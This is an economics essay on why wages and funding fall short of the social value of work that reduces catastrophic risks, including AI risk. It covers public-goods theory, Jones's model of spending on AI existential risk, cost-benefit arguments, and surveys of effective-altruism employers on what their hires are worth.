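# Why labor markets underprice work that reduces catastrophic risks

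## How a wage can fall below the social value of the work

Safety work is paid work whose main purpose is to make a catastrophe less likely or less severe. For example, virologists develop vaccines against diseases that have not broken out yet, and computer scientists study how to keep advanced artificial intelligence (AI) under human control.

The social value of a piece of work is the sum of what it is worth to everyone it affects. Its private value is the part that reaches the employer or funder who pays for it. The two are nearly equal for a haircut, but the private value of research that makes a pandemic slightly less likely is far below its social value, because most of the people who benefit will never deal with the laboratory. Employers pay for private value, so economists expect a labor market without intervention to underprice safety work, through low pay, too few jobs, or both.

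### What an employer will pay

In a competitive labor market, pay follows the value of a worker's extra output to the employer. Suppose a software engineer adds $200,000 a year to the revenue of whichever company hires her. A company that pays her $140,000 keeps the other $60,000, so a rival can profit by offering $150,000. The bidding stops near $200,000 because no company gains by paying her more than she brings in. When many workers have the same skills, a company keeps hiring until the last one hired adds only as much revenue as the going wage.

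Now suppose the engineer also maintains free software that saves strangers $300,000 a year. The social value of her work is then $500,000 a year. None of the $300,000 reaches her employer or its rivals, so none of them includes it in a wage offer.

Lockwood, Nathanson and Weyl (2015), in *Taxation and the Allocation of Talent*, built a model of career choice on the difference between what work pays and its social value. In the model, a worker earns her private product, which is her productivity times her hours times a factor that depends on how much other professions produce. Scientists whose discoveries raise that factor for everyone else earn nothing extra. Conversely, a profession whose members mostly win money from one another can earn more than it adds.

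### Public goods and free-riding

A public good is something that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others, and that nobody can stop others from enjoying. Flood walls and national defense are the usual examples, and a lower risk of human extinction is about as pure an example as possible.

The economist James Buchanan, in *Pure and Impure Public Goods*, used bread for the contrast. Nobody else puts any value on the bread you eat. The right amount is the one at which your own valuation of another loaf equals the cost of baking it, and an ordinary market gets there. With a public good, one unit serves everybody at once, so everybody's valuation counts. Paul Samuelson gave the general rule in 1954: provide the good until the sum of everyone's marginal benefits equals the marginal cost. "Marginal" here means "from one more unit". For n people,

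MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC.

Suppose a village of 100 households sits behind a flood wall, and each extra foot of wall costs $3,000. The first extra foot is worth $60 to each household, the second $40 and the third $20, so the village as a whole gains $6,000, $4,000 and $2,000. The village should build two feet, because the third would cost more than it is worth. Yet no household would build even the first foot alone, because it would spend $3,000 to get $60 worth of protection.

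Asking for voluntary contributions may not help, because a household that gives nothing gets the same wall as its neighbors. Economists call it free-riding when someone enjoys a public good and leaves others to pay for it. If a household's bill depends on how much it says the wall is worth to it, it also has a reason to understate that value. Neighbors can notice and complain in a village, but not among hundreds of millions of strangers.

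### Ten cents each

Applying Samuelson's condition to a catastrophe requires a price for small changes in the risk of death. The value of a statistical life is the total amount people would pay for small risk reductions that together save one life on average. If 1,000 people would each pay $10,000 to avoid a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. The figure is not the price of any particular person's life.

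Thaler and Rosen (1976), in *The Value of Saving a Life*, estimated how much more workers earn in occupations with higher death rates, and used this to infer what people will pay for their own safety. They left out what family and friends would pay in addition, and described their estimates as conservative.

Ten million dollars is a round figure for the value of a statistical life in US policy, but it is now low. The figure in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) passed $10 million for 2017 and is $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. Official practice has also become less uniform. In January 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency decided to stop calculating the economic benefits of better health when it sets air pollution limits (Feldscher, 2026, *EPA will no longer consider health-related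 monetary benefits of reducing air pollution*).

Suppose a researcher's work lowers the chance that everyone dies by 1 in 100 million. At $10 million per statistical life, that reduction is worth ten cents to each of about 340 million Americans, or $34 million in total. Using the Department of Transportation's current value of a statistical life would raise those figures to about 14 cents and $48 million.

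No individual would pay a worker's salary for ten cents' worth of safety. A company with 10,000 employees and shareholders would get $1,000 worth, even if it counted the safety of all of them as its own benefit. Covering a $200,000 salary would require two million people to contribute the full ten cents each. Any one of them could keep the money and lose almost nothing, since the job does not depend on a single contribution. A government can avoid this problem with a tax of less than a tenth of a cent per person.

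Samuelson's condition also determines when to stop hiring. If each additional researcher costs $200,000 and does a little less good than the one before, the country should keep hiring until the next one would lower the risk by only about 1 in 17 billion, because the benefits to its 340 million people would then add up to $200,000.

The 1 in 100 million figure is the weakest part of this calculation. Nobody can observe how much one researcher changes the chance of an event that has never happened, and a researcher's work could have negative social value if it helped speed up a dangerous technology. The price is also open to question. People who take risky jobs are weighing the risk of their own deaths, so their choices may be a poor guide to what they would pay to prevent a catastrophe that would also kill everyone they know.

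### Why catastrophes widen the gap

Andrew Leigh, an economist and a minister in the Australian government, took human extinction as the subject of his Giblin Lecture at the University of Tasmania in May 2026, the text of which is the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026). Leigh writes M for mitigation effort and puts the problem in one line:

MSB(M) > MPB(M).

The marginal social benefit is what one more unit of effort is worth to everybody, and the marginal private benefit is what it is worth to whoever makes the effort. In the example of the researcher, the social benefit is $34 million for Americans alone, while the private benefit to any one American who might pay is ten cents.

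In Leigh's framework, the probability of extinction rises with A, the stock of dangerous capability, and falls with D, the stock of defensive capacity. Screening synthetic DNA orders slows the growth of A, while a vaccine platform that adapts quickly to new diseases adds to D. Whoever funds either one pays now, but the benefits are spread thinly over many people and many years.

Leigh's explanation for the inequality begins with future people, who have the most to lose from extinction but cannot vote, bargain, buy insurance, sue for damages or compensate anyone for protecting them. As Leigh states, this part of the argument holds only for those who give moral weight to lives that extinction would prevent. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and a person who never exists loses nothing.

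Countries can free-ride on one another even without that premise. If Australia pays for safer laboratories, the risk falls for everyone but only Australian taxpayers bear the cost, so every government has some reason to wait for the others. A large country may still find the spending worthwhile, as the $34 million shows. But the United States has only about 4 percent of the world's population, so a US government that counts only the benefits to Americans will spend much less than the benefits to the whole world would justify.

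Companies and states that advance capabilities gain profits or strategic advantage, but much of the benefit of improving defenses goes to rivals and later generations. Inventive people can therefore earn more by working on capabilities than on defenses, even when both require the same skills.

Leigh adds two more forces to these three. One is the politics of prevention, in which an official who averts a disaster has nothing visible to show for it. The other is uncertainty about the risk. Insurers can price the risk of a house fire because they know from long records that the yearly chance is about 1 in 300. No such record exists for extinction, and Leigh worries that policymakers' estimates may be too low. They could also be too high, so uncertainty alone does not tell us which way the estimates are wrong, but it makes it easier for everyone involved to put off paying.

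Companies still benefit from reducing these risks, and several recent works on AI examine how much their self-interest motivates them to do so. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it motivates them least when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) modeled a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several competing firms build products on it. In this model, competition generally pushes the product firms to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profit. The provider may invest too little, because the product firms do not fully pay it for the benefit they receive. Tsoy was concerned with toxicity, malicious use and misinformation, and product firms can win customers by doing better on some of those. A firm would probably find it harder to win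 customers by slightly reducing the risk of extinction, because its rivals' customers would benefit too.

Fear of losing future profits gives a company some reason to prevent a catastrophe that would destroy it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two profit-maximizing AI firms facing a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. When the firms are equally capable, they pause if their capabilities are only modestly ahead of what safety research and institutions can handle, but they race if the gap is larger. The two companies' profits are also small compared with what everyone else would lose.

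A company may be able to earn back the cost of refining a safety method it already uses in its products. But exploratory research has large upfront costs, and others can copy its results. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) gives these as reasons to suspect that companies do too little exploratory research. According to the paper, it is unclear how much of the remaining safety research is exploratory.

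### Most innovators capture little

A gap between value and reward is common. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in the US nonfarm business sector have captured about 2.2 percent of the total surplus from their innovations since the Second World War, according to *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. He estimates that an innovator keeps 7 percent of the surplus in the first year. That share then falls by 20 percent a year as patents expire and competitors imitate or overtake the original, leaving about 3 percent by the fifth year. Most of the remaining surplus goes to customers through lower prices.

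Nordhaus's 2.2 percent figure covers only profits above a normal return on investment. Researchers' salaries are among the costs subtracted to calculate those profits, so the figure can't tell us what a researcher should earn. But it does show that most innovation is worth far more than anyone pays for it, so being underpaid in this sense doesn't make safety work a special case. That would require evidence that the captured share of the value is smaller for safety work than for other useful work.

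That share varies widely around the average. According to the NBER summary, knowledge about weather forecasting is in the public domain and its producers can hardly charge for it, while drug companies with strong patents may keep a large fraction of the gains. Safety work includes both kinds. Anyone can use a published method for testing AI models, so its developers can hardly charge for it, whereas a patented vaccine against a future pandemic can earn money if that pandemic occurs.

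Estimates for whole professions also suggest large gaps. *Which professions are paid too much given their value to society?* (2017), by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, converted a later version of Lockwood, Nathanson and Weyl's figures into dollars per job. A spillover here is the benefit to people other than the worker and the employer, or the harm if it is negative.

| Profession | Mean income | Estimated spillover per job |
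|---|---|---|
| Research | $107,782 | +$950,440 |
| Teaching | $66,300 | +$130,706 |
| Engineering and programming | $127,920 | +$18,720 |
| Finance | $318,933 | −$104,000 |

The figure in the first row may be too high. It averages three estimates of the spillover from research, which range from 3.0 to 20.5 percent of national income. The highest is based on what people would pay for the longer lives made possible by medical research. To get a figure per job, 80,000 Hours assumed that researchers earn 1.1 percent of national income. The 2015 draft by Lockwood and colleagues gives 1.8 percent. With that share, the spillover per job would fall to roughly $580,000, or about $180,000 using the lowest of the three estimates, which is still more than the average researcher's pay. 80,000 Hours nevertheless thought its figures in general were more likely to be too large than too small.

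"Research" in these data covers professors and scientists of every kind, with no separate category for safety work, so the data provide a baseline for researchers in general. If a typical scientist already provides others with benefits worth more than her pay, a safety researcher who does the same is not unusual, and the case for treating her field differently has to rest on the forces that Leigh describes.

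### Low pay or too few jobs

Lockwood and colleagues calculated that a subsidy aimed at research would raise welfare more than 40 times as much as their best general income tax, though the result depends heavily on the same uncertain spillovers. The effect of such a subsidy depends on how workers respond. Extra money in a field can raise pay or create jobs, and a shortage of money can likewise mean lower pay or fewer jobs.

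Suppose a machine-learning engineer could earn $300,000 at an ordinary software company and would like a safety job just as much. A safety organization could not hire her for $200,000, and if it offered $400,000, it would get far more applicants than it needed and could offer less. If workers move freely between the two kinds of job, the wage settles at $300,000 in both. Now suppose the funders of safety work have $30 million a year, enough for 100 people, but the social value of the work would justify $300 million, enough for 1,000. Then 900 jobs are missing, but comparing salaries would not reveal the shortfall because everyone in the field earns the market rate.

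If the number of qualified people is fixed, the reverse happens, and ten times the money would hire the same 100 people at ten times the pay. Most labor markets lie somewhere between these cases. Economists measure where using the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which the number of willing workers grows when pay rises by 1 percent. If the elasticity is e, a small increase in a field's total wage bill splits between higher pay and more posts in the proportion 1 to e, so four-fifths of the new money goes into posts when the elasticity is 4, but only one-fifth when it is 0.25.

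The number of American scientists seems to have responded only weakly to wages in the late twentieth century. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) found that federal R&D spending significantly raised scientists' wages, especially those of physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work is close to defense. He concluded that the usual estimates of how much research such spending produces may be 30 to 50 percent too high. Private companies also had to pay the higher wages, which crowded out some of their own research. In *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?*, Paul Romer criticized the US government for subsidizing companies' demand for scientists without considering whether universities would train more of them.

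An aeronautical engineer takes many years to train, and few people in other occupations can do the job. Safety employers that can recruit from neighboring fields are closer to the case where workers move freely. In that case little can be learned from salaries, and better evidence comes from the number of posts, the number of good applicants for each, and how long vacancies stay open. It may therefore be true that no safety worker is underpaid and that the field is still too small. Showing that it is too small requires showing that another post would be worth more than it costs, which again depends on numbers like the 1 in 100 million.

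### Other reasons for a difference in pay

Even where safety jobs do pay less than similar jobs elsewhere, the reason may be harmless. A compensating differential is the part of a pay difference that offsets how pleasant, risky or meaningful a job is. The idea goes back to Adam Smith. Thaler and Rosen treat a job as a package deal, in which workers sell their labor and at the same time buy their working conditions. In their simplest example an accident with probability p costs a worker the fraction k of the wage, and insurance is available at a fair price. Wages must then follow

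W(p) = C / (1 − pk),

where C is the pay in a perfectly safe job. If the chance of an accident is 10 percent and an accident costs half the wage, the risky job pays about 5 percent more, which leaves expected earnings the same in both.

People often accept lower pay for work they find meaningful. An engineer who leaves a $300,000 job for a $220,000 job in safety because it seems more worthwhile gives up $80,000 a year to do that work. Lockwood and colleagues include such "callings" in their model. The lower salary is therefore not evidence that the employer undervalues the work, but there may still be too few such jobs.

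Another explanation is monopsony, in which an employer or funder is large enough to influence the wage. For example, an organization that pays ten researchers $100,000 each might have to offer $104,000 to attract an eleventh, and then pay the other ten the same. Hiring her would add $104,000 in salary and $40,000 in raises, or $144,000 in all. If her work has a private value of $130,000, the organization will not hire her, even though she would accept $104,000. Pay and the number of jobs are both lower than they would be if many employers competed. A charitable funder that supports much of a small field may have this kind of influence without seeking it. It has less influence over the pay of engineers who can easily leave for a software company.

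### Paying for effort or for results

A government or donor that wants to close the gap has to raise the private value of the work, and can pay before or after the work is done. With push funding, the funder pays for effort in advance, through a grant or a salary. The researcher has an income while working, and the funder bears the loss if the project produces nothing. With pull funding, such as a prize, the funder promises money in advance but pays only for a result. Researchers or their investors cover the costs in the meantime, and bear the loss if the work never produces that result.

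Pull funding also requires a result that someone can specify beforehand and check afterwards, such as a vaccine that passes its trials. Preventing a catastrophe doesn't qualify, because nobody can tell whose work prevented it or whether it would otherwise have happened. Funders who want to pay for results in safety work have to reward a more limited result than safety itself, such as a mathematical proof, a working tool or a product that meets a standard.

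## What cutting AI's existential risk is worth: Charles Jones's calculation

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a collapse from which humanity never recovers. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones concluded that the United States could in most cases justify spending at least 1 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) a year to lower the existential risk from AI. His main calculations give no weight to future generations, so the conclusion does not require Leigh's premise about people who are not yet born. However, his central figures appear to be too high to serve as a yardstick for actual spending.

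### From Covid to $100,000 a person

Jones begins with Covid-19, which killed 1.3 million people in the United States. He puts the mortality rate at about 0.3 percent. People cut back sharply on economic activity to avoid infection, and the country lost nearly 4 percent of GDP. For AI, Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question. He argues that if it made sense to give up 4 percent of GDP over a risk of 0.3 percent, a similar sacrifice to reduce the risk from AI may make sense too.

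Jones does not rely heavily on the analogy, because the pandemic was short and nobody has shown that 4 percent was the right amount. The 0.3 percent is the share of people who died despite the precautions, so it does not measure how many deaths the lost output prevented. People who stayed at home also protected themselves as well as others, while someone who pays for AI safety gets almost none of the benefit.

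Jones's second argument uses the value of a statistical life. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). If the danger is 10 to 20 years away, people could spread the payment over those years, at roughly 5 to 10 percent of their income a year. That is the most they should pay to remove the whole risk. The amount they should actually pay depends on how much of the risk the money removes.

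### The model

In the model, a typical person has income y and divides it between consumption c and spending on safety x. At the end of the period, everyone dies with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. The person chooses x to maximize

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) · β · V,

where u(c) is the satisfaction from consuming now, V is the value of the rest of life, and β is a discount factor that makes later benefits count for a little less. At the best choice, the last dollar spent on safety does as much good as the last dollar consumed. Jones rearranges this condition into

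s / (1 − s) = η · δ · v.

Here s is the share of income spent on safety, and v is the value of remaining life divided by a year's consumption. The elasticity η is the percentage by which the risk, δ, falls when safety spending rises by 1 percent. For a quick estimate, Jones sets η at 0.01, δ at 1 percent and v at 180, which is $10 million divided by annual consumption of about $56,000. The product of the three is 1.8 percent, and he considers all three inputs low.

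The full version needs a formula for how spending lowers the risk. If g is total spending measured in years of GDP, Jones's formula amounts to

risk = δ₀ · [(1 − φ) + φ · (1 − ξ)^g].

Without any spending the risk is δ₀. Money can remove only the fraction φ of it, and one full year of GDP removes the fraction ξ of that removable part. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1 percent, φ and ξ are both one half, and the danger arrives in ten years. A whole year's GDP would therefore lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. Jones finds that the country should spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which would leave a risk of 0.67 percent. He then changes one assumption at a time:

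| Change from the baseline | Best spending, percent of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Initial risk of 0.5 percent | 8.3 |
| Initial risk of 2 percent | 23.2 |
| Only 20 percent of the risk is removable | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes 20 percent of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A year's GDP removes 80 percent of the removable risk | 12.5 |
| Danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9 |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2 |
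| One future generation also counts | 29.5 |

The yearly share is lower when the danger is further off, partly because the spending can be spread over more years. It is also lower when spending is very effective, because a smaller amount then achieves most of the risk reduction that money can buy.

Since nobody knows the true values, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random, including initial risks between 0 and 2 percent. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in about 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent. (The lecture published by the Australian Treasury mistakenly gives the 8 percent average as Jones's baseline.) In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones put the minimum of 1 percent at more than $310 billion a year and called the right amount "way bigger than anything we're spending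 now."

The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner reached a similar view using a different model. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, they found that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies very large spending on AI safety, and that in some cases a typical person would prefer not to develop the technology at all.

### Ten years of spending at the price of one

Jones gives a test for whether a country should spend anything. In his baseline, removing all the removable risk is worth about 60 percent of a year's GDP. He multiplies this figure by ξ, the effectiveness of spending, and by the number of years T, and spending is worthwhile only if the result is above 1. The baseline result is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If spending were one-fifth as effective, the result would be 0.6, and the country should spend nothing.

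The test justifies too much spending, and the percentages in the table are too high. If removing a 1 percent risk is worth $100,000 to each person, removing a quarter of that risk is worth $25,000. In the baseline, removing that quarter costs a full year's GDP, or $85,000 per person. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years would cost each person about $134,000 and remove a third of the risk, which is worth about $33,000.

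The mismatch seems to come from the units of time. Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption, but in his model ten years of spending cost only as much as one. Counting every year's cost in full removes T from the test and lowers the baseline result from 3 to 0.3. Optimal spending is then zero in every row of the table except the last, where it is about 5 percent of GDP. Jones's August 2025 slides contain the same baseline and results.

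The correction makes the answer depend much more on the inputs, but it does not show that the United States spends enough. With Jones's other baseline values, spending is worthwhile only if the initial risk is above about 2.4 percent. At 5 percent, the lower of the two survey medians, the best amount is about 8 percent of GDP a year. The other important input is ξ, which Jones had no data to estimate.

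### How much risk a dollar removes

At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. Spending one percent of GDP a year for ten years would cost about $3.1 trillion, so it would have to lower existential risk by about 0.09 percentage points to be worth the cost. In Jones's baseline, it would lower the risk by only about 0.03 points.

The same arithmetic applies to one worker. At the baseline level of effectiveness, the first $200,000 spent on safety lowers the risk by about 1 in 45 billion, which is worth $76,000 to all Americans together. A researcher paid $200,000 for this work would be overpaid. If the work were ten times as effective, it would be worth $760,000 and she would be underpaid. The number of lives at stake is the same in both cases, so high stakes alone cannot justify any wage.

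Jones's formula probably understates how much risk the first dollars would remove. In the baseline, the first dollar removes only about 1.4 times as much risk as the average dollar in a program that spends a full year's GDP. A real program would start with the most promising projects, so its first few billion dollars could be many times as effective as its last few billion.

Other economists assume that safety work is far more productive. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and research on more capable models. In one scenario, full-speed development brings a 25 percent chance of catastrophe. If the company moves computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, customers lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have received over 18 months, and the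 chance falls to 14 percent. Gan describes such results as scenarios built on judgments about risk, not as estimates. Assumptions about the productivity of safety work thus range from a quarter of a percentage point for a year's GDP to 11 points for a few months of computing power, which suggests how little anyone knows about it.

### Does a dangerous future make safety worth less?

Some philosophers claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value because of all the centuries that could follow. David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, argues that this claim fits badly with the belief that the risk is high. His simplest model gives every century the same value v and the same probability r of ending in extinction. The expected value of the future is then

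v · (1 − r) / r.

The future is worth only four centuries if the risk is 20 percent per century, but nearly a thousand if it is 0.1 percent. Lowering this century's risk by a tenth of a percentage point is worth half a century when the risk per century is 0.2 percent. It is worth only 1/200 of a century when the risk is 20 percent, because humanity would probably die out within the next few centuries even if it survived this one.

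The way around this is to assume that the danger is temporary. If the risk is 20 percent per century for two centuries and then drops to 0.1 percent, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts for 20 centuries, the same cut is worth less than half a century. Thorstad compares someone with a 20 percent chance of dying on each day of a weekend to someone who faces that chance every day for a year. The first has good reason to try to survive the weekend, but the second will almost certainly die whatever he does. Thorstad finds the usual arguments for a short period of danger weak, including the hope that humanity will grow wiser or settle other planets. He leaves aside the argument that advanced AI could itself end the danger.

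Thorstad's objection hardly applies to Jones's calculation, which counts only the remaining years of people alive today. Thorstad accepts that his argument does little to weaken the case for measures that benefit the present generation. Other dangers do reduce the value of people's remaining years, and Jones notes that his model can include them through the discount factor, but the effect is modest. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe from all causes at one in six over a century. Spread evenly over the century, that risk would lower the value of a 40-year-old's remaining life by less than 5 percent.

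Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, questioned a different assumption, that humanity would recover from any disaster short of extinction. People who give extinction special priority usually assume this, and so conclude that only extinction has permanent effects. Whether the population recovers depends on how many children the survivors have. In a Malthusian model, where natural resources limit the population, a disaster leaves more land for each survivor, families grow, and the population returns to its old level. If social norms determine family size, a population cut in half stays at half. In a third model, by the economists Gary Becker and Robert Barro, a loss can grow over time because workers become scarce, wages rise, and people spend more time working and less raising children. When Alexandrie and Eden put standard numbers into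 this model, losses of more than about 13 percent of the population grew.

Smaller gains can also last forever if smaller losses can. Alexandrie and Eden estimate that it costs about $45,000 to save a life with malaria bed nets and add enough capital to keep the economy in proportion. If the Becker-Barro model held indefinitely, this spending would create roughly a thousand times as many future lives per dollar as biosecurity spending does in a published estimate. They warn against taking the figure literally, since the model is unlikely to hold for that long. Their argument is about what a donor should choose first when future generations count equally, and they accept that many measures against catastrophes pass an ordinary cost-benefit test.

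### Discount rates and unknown odds

Discounting matters a great deal when the benefits are centuries away. Leigh points out that at 5 percent a year, one life today is worth more than 8 billion lives in 500 years. Over a decade, discounting matters much less. Jones uses a rate of 1 percent. A rate of 7 percent, the higher of the two that US regulators are told to use, would roughly halve the value of a benefit ten years away. That could change the conclusion for a program whose benefits barely exceed its costs, but not for one whose benefits are ten times its costs.

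People may also discount the future more heavily because they expect a catastrophe. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) found that people can partly or fully offset the risk of their own death by having children, but that nothing offsets the risk of extinction. A higher risk of extinction therefore makes people more impatient and less willing to invest in preventing it. This may help explain why societies spend so little on prevention, but it doesn't justify spending so little.

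The probabilities are a harder problem because there is no sound basis for putting a number on the risk of AI catastrophe. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty. Jones tries many values, but his simulations stop at a risk of 2 percent, below both survey medians. When he allowed risks of up to 10 percent, the average result rose from 8.1 to 20.7 percent of GDP. Both averages share the problem with the cost of spending, but they still show how much the result depends on the range the modeler picks.

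### The case from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, start from a list of measures instead of a share of GDP. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. They use Ord's estimates for the next hundred years to calculate a risk of about 1.85 percent per decade, which gives the average American about a 1 percent chance of dying in such an event within ten years. That is roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

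The measures include better protective equipment, vaccines for the most threatening families of viruses, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control, and research on AI safety. They would cost less than $400 billion over a decade. Shulman and Thornley judge that together these would lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. This would save 181,500 American lives on average. The calculation then uses cautious values throughout:

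- At $7 million per life, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range at the time, the benefit is $1.27 trillion.
- If all the costs come at the start, all the benefits come after ten years and the discount rate is 7 percent, the benefit shrinks to $646 billion.
- About 80 percent of that, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive.

The program's benefits exceed its costs even with the last figure. Under the assumptions that Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, including a 0.5-point reduction in risk, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

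The arguments of Thorstad and of Alexandrie and Eden do little to weaken this case, because the benefits to people now alive are enough to justify the program, and the calculation already includes a high discount rate. The probabilities are still uncertain. The risk reduction of 0.1 percentage points is a judgment, which Shulman and Thornley defend by asking the reader to imagine a large set of worlds consistent with the evidence, and to accept that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. If the true reduction were below about 0.08 percentage points, the program would fail their most cautious test, which counts only Americans already alive.

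The case for spending to reduce risk is stronger for pandemics than for AI because it doesn't require an estimate for an unprecedented event. Covid cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and a pandemic that bad comes about once a century. Lowering the yearly chance of one from 1 percent to 0.8 percent would be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the pandemic measures would cost.

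Their proposal for AI is also far smaller than Jones's. It allows up to $10 billion over the decade for AI safety and governance, while 1 percent of GDP over the same period would be more than $3 trillion. Returns would fall as spending grew, partly because measures overlap. In their example, safer research and early detection would each halve the risk from engineered pathogens if introduced alone, from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, but whichever came second would remove only another 0.25 percentage points. The first $10 billion for AI is therefore much easier to justify than the last of Jones's trillions. Even on the most cautious test, it would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 52,000.

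## What employers said their hires were worth

Shulman and Thornley, like Charles Jones, valued safety work by the lives it might save. Another approach is to ask employers how much money they would want to go without a worker. Leaders in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, have answered such questions several times since 2017. Many of the movement's organizations work on catastrophic risks from AI and engineered diseases, but others work on global poverty or animal welfare, so the answers cover more than safety work.

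A charity that exists to prevent catastrophes counts a reduction in risk as a benefit, even though it cannot sell that reduction. A safety worker is therefore worth more to such a charity than to an ordinary company, but the charity still has to pay her from donations.

### The 2024 survey

Rethink Priorities, a research organization, surveyed 25 people at the 2024 Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting for leaders of organizations that build and support the movement. They imagined a typical hiring round and stated how much money would make up for hiring their second choice instead of their first, and how much would make up for leaving the post empty. They also imagined someone with the same lifetime potential joining the movement, and stated how much money would be equally good for the movement as a whole. The average answers were:

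| What the money would make up for | Junior | Senior |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring the second choice instead of the first | $88,737 | $455,278 |
| Leaving the post empty | $272,222 | $1,450,000 |
| Such a person not joining the movement | $2,037,500 | $7,308,333 |

The first row is the best guide to what an employer should bid for a particular person, because an employer who loses the first choice can usually hire the second. On average, second choices were worth about $190,000 more than an empty post for junior jobs and $995,000 more for senior ones. The median for a junior second choice was only $95,000, which might barely cover the cost of making the hire.

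On each question, the median value of a senior hire was four to five times that of a junior one. Rethink Priorities suspected that the ratio of senior to junior pay is lower than that at many of these organizations. If so, senior pay falls further below stated value than junior pay does. The published results include no salaries, so readers can't calculate the gap for any particular job.

### Why the 2018 figures were larger

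The best-known figures come from 80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018), a survey of 37 leaders. The employers included the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI safety, and Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving. The leaders said how much compensation they would need if a typical recent hire had to stop working for anyone for three years. The average was $7.4 million for a senior hire (median $3 million) and $1.05 million for a junior hire (median $450,000).

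The three-year period explains part of the difference from 2024. Dividing the averages by three gives about $2.5 million and $350,000 a year. The 2024 questions did not specify a period, so the two surveys are still hard to compare. In the 2018 question, the worker could not go to another organization either, so a leader who cared about the whole movement had to count that loss too. The question also did not allow for a replacement, and it was about someone the employer had already found and trained.

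80,000 Hours' 2019 follow-up, *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much*, offered further explanations. If a hiring round takes a month of senior staff time and the organization values that month at $100,000, each person already hired is worth $100,000 more to it than an equally good person it would still have to recruit. Some organizations could also raise money easily. Another donation was worth little to them, so they would want a very large one in exchange for losing even an ordinary worker.

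Large differences between candidates could also be real. In an example from the same follow-up, three candidates would produce work worth $150,000, $110,000 and $100,000 a year, and each would take up $100,000 of a manager's time. Subtracting the cost of that time leaves $50,000, $10,000 and nothing. The best candidate produces 36 percent more than the second but is worth five times as much to the employer.

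In the 2018 survey, eighteen respondents estimated what Open Philanthropy should pay to add someone to the movement who could get a job in technical AI safety research at OpenAI, DeepMind or MIRI. The median was $2.5 million, compared with $950,000 for someone who could get a job researching catastrophic biological risks at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. These figures can cover a whole career, so they are not comparable with a yearly salary.

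### How far to trust the answers

The 2024 sample was small and unusual. The organizers had chosen the forum's attendees with a particular focus on branding and funding decisions. Rethink Priorities also sent a shorter survey to other organizations, but only seven people replied.

The highest answer to a question about hires was typically 100 to 1,000 times the lowest. Some of that spread may reflect real differences between organizations. But a few very high answers can dominate an average, and the averages in the table are well above the typical answer.

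Respondents had 30 minutes for the whole survey and found these questions especially hard. Rethink Priorities warned that the answers may partly reflect confusion, and some respondents later said they had felt rushed. The 2018 results had similar problems. The median for a senior hire had risen from $1 million in 2017 to $3 million, although the question was nearly the same. 80,000 Hours advised people not to rely on the precise numbers when making decisions.

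Leaders may also exaggerate the value of their staff, and so of their own work. Rethink Priorities noted that different wordings of the question had produced high figures over the years. It guessed that if the figures are misleading, leaders were more likely trying to give an answer that looked good than confused by the question.

Critics have checked whether the answers are consistent with one another. One divided the value of a person joining the movement by the value of hiring a first choice over a second choice. With the figures in the table, this gives 23 for junior hires and 16 for senior ones. If a junior job lasts three years and a senior job ten, a person would have to work for about 70 years in junior jobs or 160 in senior ones to produce that much value. Rethink Priorities instead compared joining the movement with filling a post that would otherwise stay empty, and found a median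 ratio of about 5, which is a plausible number of jobs for one career.

The critic's method probably understates what a newcomer adds. When she takes a job, the employer's second choice is free to work elsewhere, perhaps in place of someone less suitable, who can then move too. The movement gains from each of these steps. Rethink Priorities' method probably overstates what she adds, because it treats every job she takes as one that nobody else would have filled. Her value is probably between the two estimates.

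### Why pay stays below the stated value

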